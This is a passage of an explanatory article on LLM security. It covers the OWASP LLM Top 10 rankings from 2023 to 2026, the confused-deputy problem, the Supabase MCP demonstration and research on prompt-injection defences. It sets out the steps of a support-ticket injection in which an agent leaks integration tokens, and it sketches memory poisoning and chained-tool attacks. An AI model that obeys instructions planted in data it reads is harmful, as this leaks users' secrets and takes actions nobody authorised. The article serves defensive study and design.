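The other four entries are training data poisoning, supply chain vulnerabilities, overreliance on LLMs, and model theft. Klondike had deliberately left out poisoning, as well as made-up answers, which are the main danger in overreliance.

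By August he was worried about the supply chain, meaning the models, data and software that a company gets from others. He said on The Application Security Podcast that people were downloading models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, without checking what was inside. Many of the files were in pickle, a format that can run an attacker's code when someone loads the model. He also described a trick from a recent DEF CON talk, in which an attacker registers a well-known company's name on Hugging Face and waits for its engineers to join the account and upload their models. Klondike said he would not be surprised if supply chain vulnerabilities rose from fifth to second or third in the next major version of the list, and they were third in the 2025 edition.

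### The rankings from 2023 to 2026

OWASP (2024) released the 2025 edition in November 2024, and the 2026 edition followed in August 2026. OWASP also renamed some entries; for example, insecure output handling became "improper output handling".

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insecure output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Training data poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
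| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |

Before 2026, the ranking relied on the contributors' judgement. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core team, told Infosecurity Magazine in 2023 that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugin design ranked lower because it affects only applications with plugins. So a rank partly reflects how many applications a risk affects, and a low-ranked risk can still be the worst one for a particular company.

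For the 2026 edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the software security company Invicti, the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and found enough detail to classify 6,639 of them. The contributors' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter.

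Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. If OWASP had averaged the two ranks with these weights, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. Sensitive information disclosure, which ranked similarly in both, would have scored about 2 and come first. OWASP must therefore have combined more detailed data than ranks, such as the number of votes, or used its own judgement to keep prompt injection at the top.

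OWASP attributes the low count to the fact that "Teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). This is plausible, but the count would also be low if experts were overrating the risk. The databases may also miss many injections, because they mostly record flaws in widely used products, and an attack on one company's own chatbot may never appear. When an injection leads to a leak, whoever classifies the incident may also count it as sensitive information disclosure. The incident data therefore can't show how common prompt injection is, and the risk's first-place ranking still depends mainly on expert opinion.

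Output handling fell the furthest in 2026, although OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically load outside images or other content mentioned in an LLM's output. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. Changes in how developers build applications may also have contributed. In 2023, a typical failure was passing an LLM's text to a function that ran it as code. Now that many LLMs can call tools directly, people may classify a similar failure as excessive agency, which rose to third. Checking output still matters, because applications that run code written by an LLM have much the same problem as in 2023.

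## Talks and posts on AI agents

Klondike's clearest statement about AI agents is a warning not to give them root access, which on a Unix computer lets them read, change or delete anything. According to a mirror of his Bluesky posts, he recalled in July 2025 that he had given this warning in his 2024 RSA Conference talk, and said that an AI with root access would become a confused deputy.

The conference page for Klondike and Wilson's session, *Securing AI Apps with the OWASP Top Ten for Large Language Models*, has a three-sentence description that doesn't mention root access, so the 2024 date depends on Klondike's memory. The date is easy to believe, since he was already telling developers in 2023 to treat an LLM as another user. His post isn't a worked-out position, but the idea behind it is much older, and other people have developed it in detail.

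### The confused deputy

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

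The compiler had permission to change that file, though the customer didn't, and it had no way to specify whose permission it was using. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could refuse to put debugging output in its own directory, but some people might have good reasons to want it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep a list of protected files and add every new one. Tymshare did let the compiler choose between its two sets of permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two.

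Hardy's solution was the "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it by typing its name.

An LLM with powerful credentials is in the compiler's position whenever it reads a stranger's text, and it is easier to misuse. The customer at Tymshare controlled one file name, but an attacker can give an LLM a whole series of instructions. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning about this, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors. He called the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but an LLM has no internal separation between instructions and data that they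 could enforce.

### The Supabase demonstration

Klondike linked to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an article about an attack involving Supabase. Many small software projects use Supabase's databases, and the company publishes a connector that lets an LLM query and change a database. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting LLMs to tools.

The security firm General Analysis described the attack in mid-2025. A business keeps its support tickets in the same database as its integration tokens, which are secret credentials for other services. The attack then goes as follows:

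1. A customer submits a support ticket containing instructions for an AI agent.
2. A developer at the business asks the agent in Cursor, an AI coding tool, to show the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket, follows the instructions and copies the tokens into the ticket's messages.
4. The customer opens the ticket again and reads the tokens.

Supabase databases can check each row of a table to decide who may see it, a feature called row-level security. This limited the customer to their own ticket. The agent, however, was using a key that skips those checks by design. The case matches Hardy's story closely:

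| | Tymshare | Supabase demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | Compiler | Agent in Cursor |
| Its power | Permission to write in its own directory | Key that skips row-level security |
| What the attacker supplied | A file name | Text in a support ticket |
| Result | Overwritten billing records | Exposed tokens |

This was a demonstration, though Pomerium called it a "data leak" and an "incident". In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the researchers "imagine a scenario", and he quoted their description of what the agent "may" do. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says there were no reports of a customer losing data through the connector. Supabase had an interest in saying so, but its account is consistent with the researchers'.

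The simplest missing control was read-only mode, which Supabase already offered and recommended. It would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. Willison calls the danger the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Read-only mode removes the third part only if the agent has no other way to send data, such as an email tool. Supabase still recommends this mode in the connector's documentation, along with turning off groups of tools the agent doesn't need.

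Least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, would have been safer. The human support staff in the demonstration already used a database account that could read and answer tickets but not open the tokens. If the agent had used that account, its request for the tokens would have failed. A gateway between the agent and the database could also have blocked the request. Pomerium, which sells security gateways, concluded that a gateway was "the only viable architectural choice", although the support staff's account would have been enough to block this request.

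The case also shows a gap in Klondike's earlier advice. In 2023 he said the database should check the permissions of the person asking. Here the person asking was the developer, who was allowed to see the tokens, but the instructions came from a customer who was not. David C recommends a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, after opening the ticket, the agent could have done only what the customer could do.

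### Defences inside and outside the model

These restrictions would matter much less if models could reliably ignore instructions in the data they read. Supabase tried to get models to do this by wrapping query results in warnings, and it experimented with using other models to detect dangerous content. The company found that this reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

In late 2025, official bodies and AI companies were pessimistic about stopping prompt injection. David C thought it might never be fully preventable, and Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's statement that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

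Models improved a lot in 2026. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against browser agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, with and without extra safeguards.

| Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

The first row comes from Anthropic, the second from VentureBeat and the third from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The jump from 8.0% to 31.5% probably reflects tougher attacks in the later test, so comparing figures within a row is more useful than comparing rows.

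Opus 5 reached zero successful attacks with the help of two safeguards outside the model. One scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and the other blocks dangerous actions. The result therefore supports Klondike's advice to put checks outside the model as much as it supports trusting the model. The test had 129 scenarios, and if they were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/129, or 2.3%.

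Even low success rates matter because attackers can try repeatedly. At 1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 malicious emails can expect about ten to work, and Anthropic said that 1% was still a "meaningful risk". In February 2026, Anthropic published results for a model operating a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, success would have been almost certain after 25 attempts, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

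The best recent evidence on models without outside help comes from Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The paper recounts that by mid-2025, fixed attacks written in advance no longer worked on the leading models. That autumn, researchers broke twelve popular defences by adapting their attacks to each one, raising attack success rates from nearly 0% to over 90%. By autumn 2026, attacks devised by people in a public contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

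Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger automated attacker and tested it on four versions of Gemini with their external safeguards turned off, and on several models with downloadable weights. The attacker could reliably make even models with a reputation for robustness follow instructions in a tool's output. It always tried to trigger a random action unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the model ends up recording health measurements. This tests whether a model follows instructions planted by someone else, separately from whether it recognizes harm. The same model might still refuse an instruction to steal tokens, so the results don't show how often thefts would succeed. Every model also became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

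Klondike's warning has therefore held up. A company can expect a leading model to ignore most injections, but it shouldn't rely on the model alone to keep strangers from misusing an account with unrestricted permissions.

### The cost of tight limits

The main argument against his advice is that restricted agents are less useful. According to The Record, David C acknowledged that his rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". For example, an assistant that loses calendar access when it opens a stranger's email cannot arrange the meeting the stranger asks for. The access that makes an agent useful also makes it worth attacking, as OpenAI noted of its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

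Asking the user to approve every action preserves more of the agent's abilities, but Supabase warns that users get tired of it.

A more promising compromise is CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), a design that Supabase recommends to companies running the whole system themselves. One LLM receives the user's request and plans the actions, but never reads untrusted text. A second LLM reads that text but has no tools. In the Supabase case, the first would plan to fetch the latest ticket and show a summary, which the second would write. Instructions in the ticket could distort the summary but could not add a step that opens the token table. CaMeL revives Hardy's idea by having ordinary code track where each piece of data came from and what the system may do with it. It is poorly suited to tasks where the agent has to read a document to find out what to do, such as "deal with the requests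 in this email".

### Extending the three boundaries

Klondike's 2023 diagram, which has three trust boundaries around the LLM, needs extending for agents. It puts outside text and private data in separate boxes, but the database in the Supabase demonstration held both, as a mailbox does. The diagram should separate the tables that strangers can write to from those they cannot.

Memory creates another path for attacks. If an agent saves notes between sessions, a malicious web page could get it to save a false address for sending invoices. When the agent loads the note a week later, the address looks like something it learned from its user. Developers therefore need to draw memory as a separate store and record the source of every note.

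Tools also need checking in combination. Kurakin and colleagues cite the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, which are each routine maintenance but together amount to ransomware. Klondike's diagram puts all server functions behind one boundary, so a developer using it could approve each of the three and miss the attack.

Some agents also start other agents. IT Revolution's 2025 talk abstract, *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, warns that agents with persistent memory and sub-agents break "every assumption" behind current security systems. That is an exaggeration, since a database can still refuse a request no matter who sends it. But one agent's output becomes another's input, so each needs its own boundary, and a sub-agent shouldn't automatically inherit all the powers of the agent that started it.

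### Promoting agents and defining terms

Klondike warns against giving agents root access, but he also promotes their use. In spring 2025 he did so in a webcast for Pax8, a marketplace that sells cloud software through IT service companies, and in a talk at CypherCon, a hacker conference in Wisconsin.

He also took part in a panel on red teaming hosted by TrojAI, a company that sells AI security products, and has called for shared definitions in the field. These are needed because "red teaming" in AI often means trying to make a model produce forbidden answers rather than imitating an attack on a whole organization. A company that pays only for a test of forbidden answers may learn nothing about whether a support ticket could expose its tokens. Published results also use different measures. Some report the share of attempts that succeed, while others report the share of scenarios in which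 at least one attempt succeeds, so the same model can look much safer or much more dangerous depending on the measure.

### His view on general intelligence

In 2025 Klondike also posted that LLMs will not lead to artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. He cited *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a model that predicts well has learned the rules behind what it predicts.

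In their main experiment, the researchers trained a small model on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's law of gravitation, but its predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples. When the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

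Models trained on the board game Othello had a similar weakness. Their top choice was a legal move more than 99% of the time, but when the researchers had them reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong yet allowed the same legal moves. The models had apparently learned little about the board beyond what they needed to choose a move.

This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without understanding the underlying rules, but weak evidence about what LLMs can eventually do, because the main experiments used small models trained only on coordinates or game moves. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading LLMs of the time, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 points on a planet's path and the force at ten of them, then asked for the force at the other points without saying that the numbers were forces. The results were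 mostly poor, but the test covered only five solar systems, and failing to recognize gravity in unlabelled numbers doesn't show that a model cannot use Newton's law.

Klondike's latest known remarks on the subject date from 2025. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, which makes it harder to argue that their reasoning ability is very limited. Experts still disagree about whether LLMs will lead to general intelligence, partly because they define the term differently.
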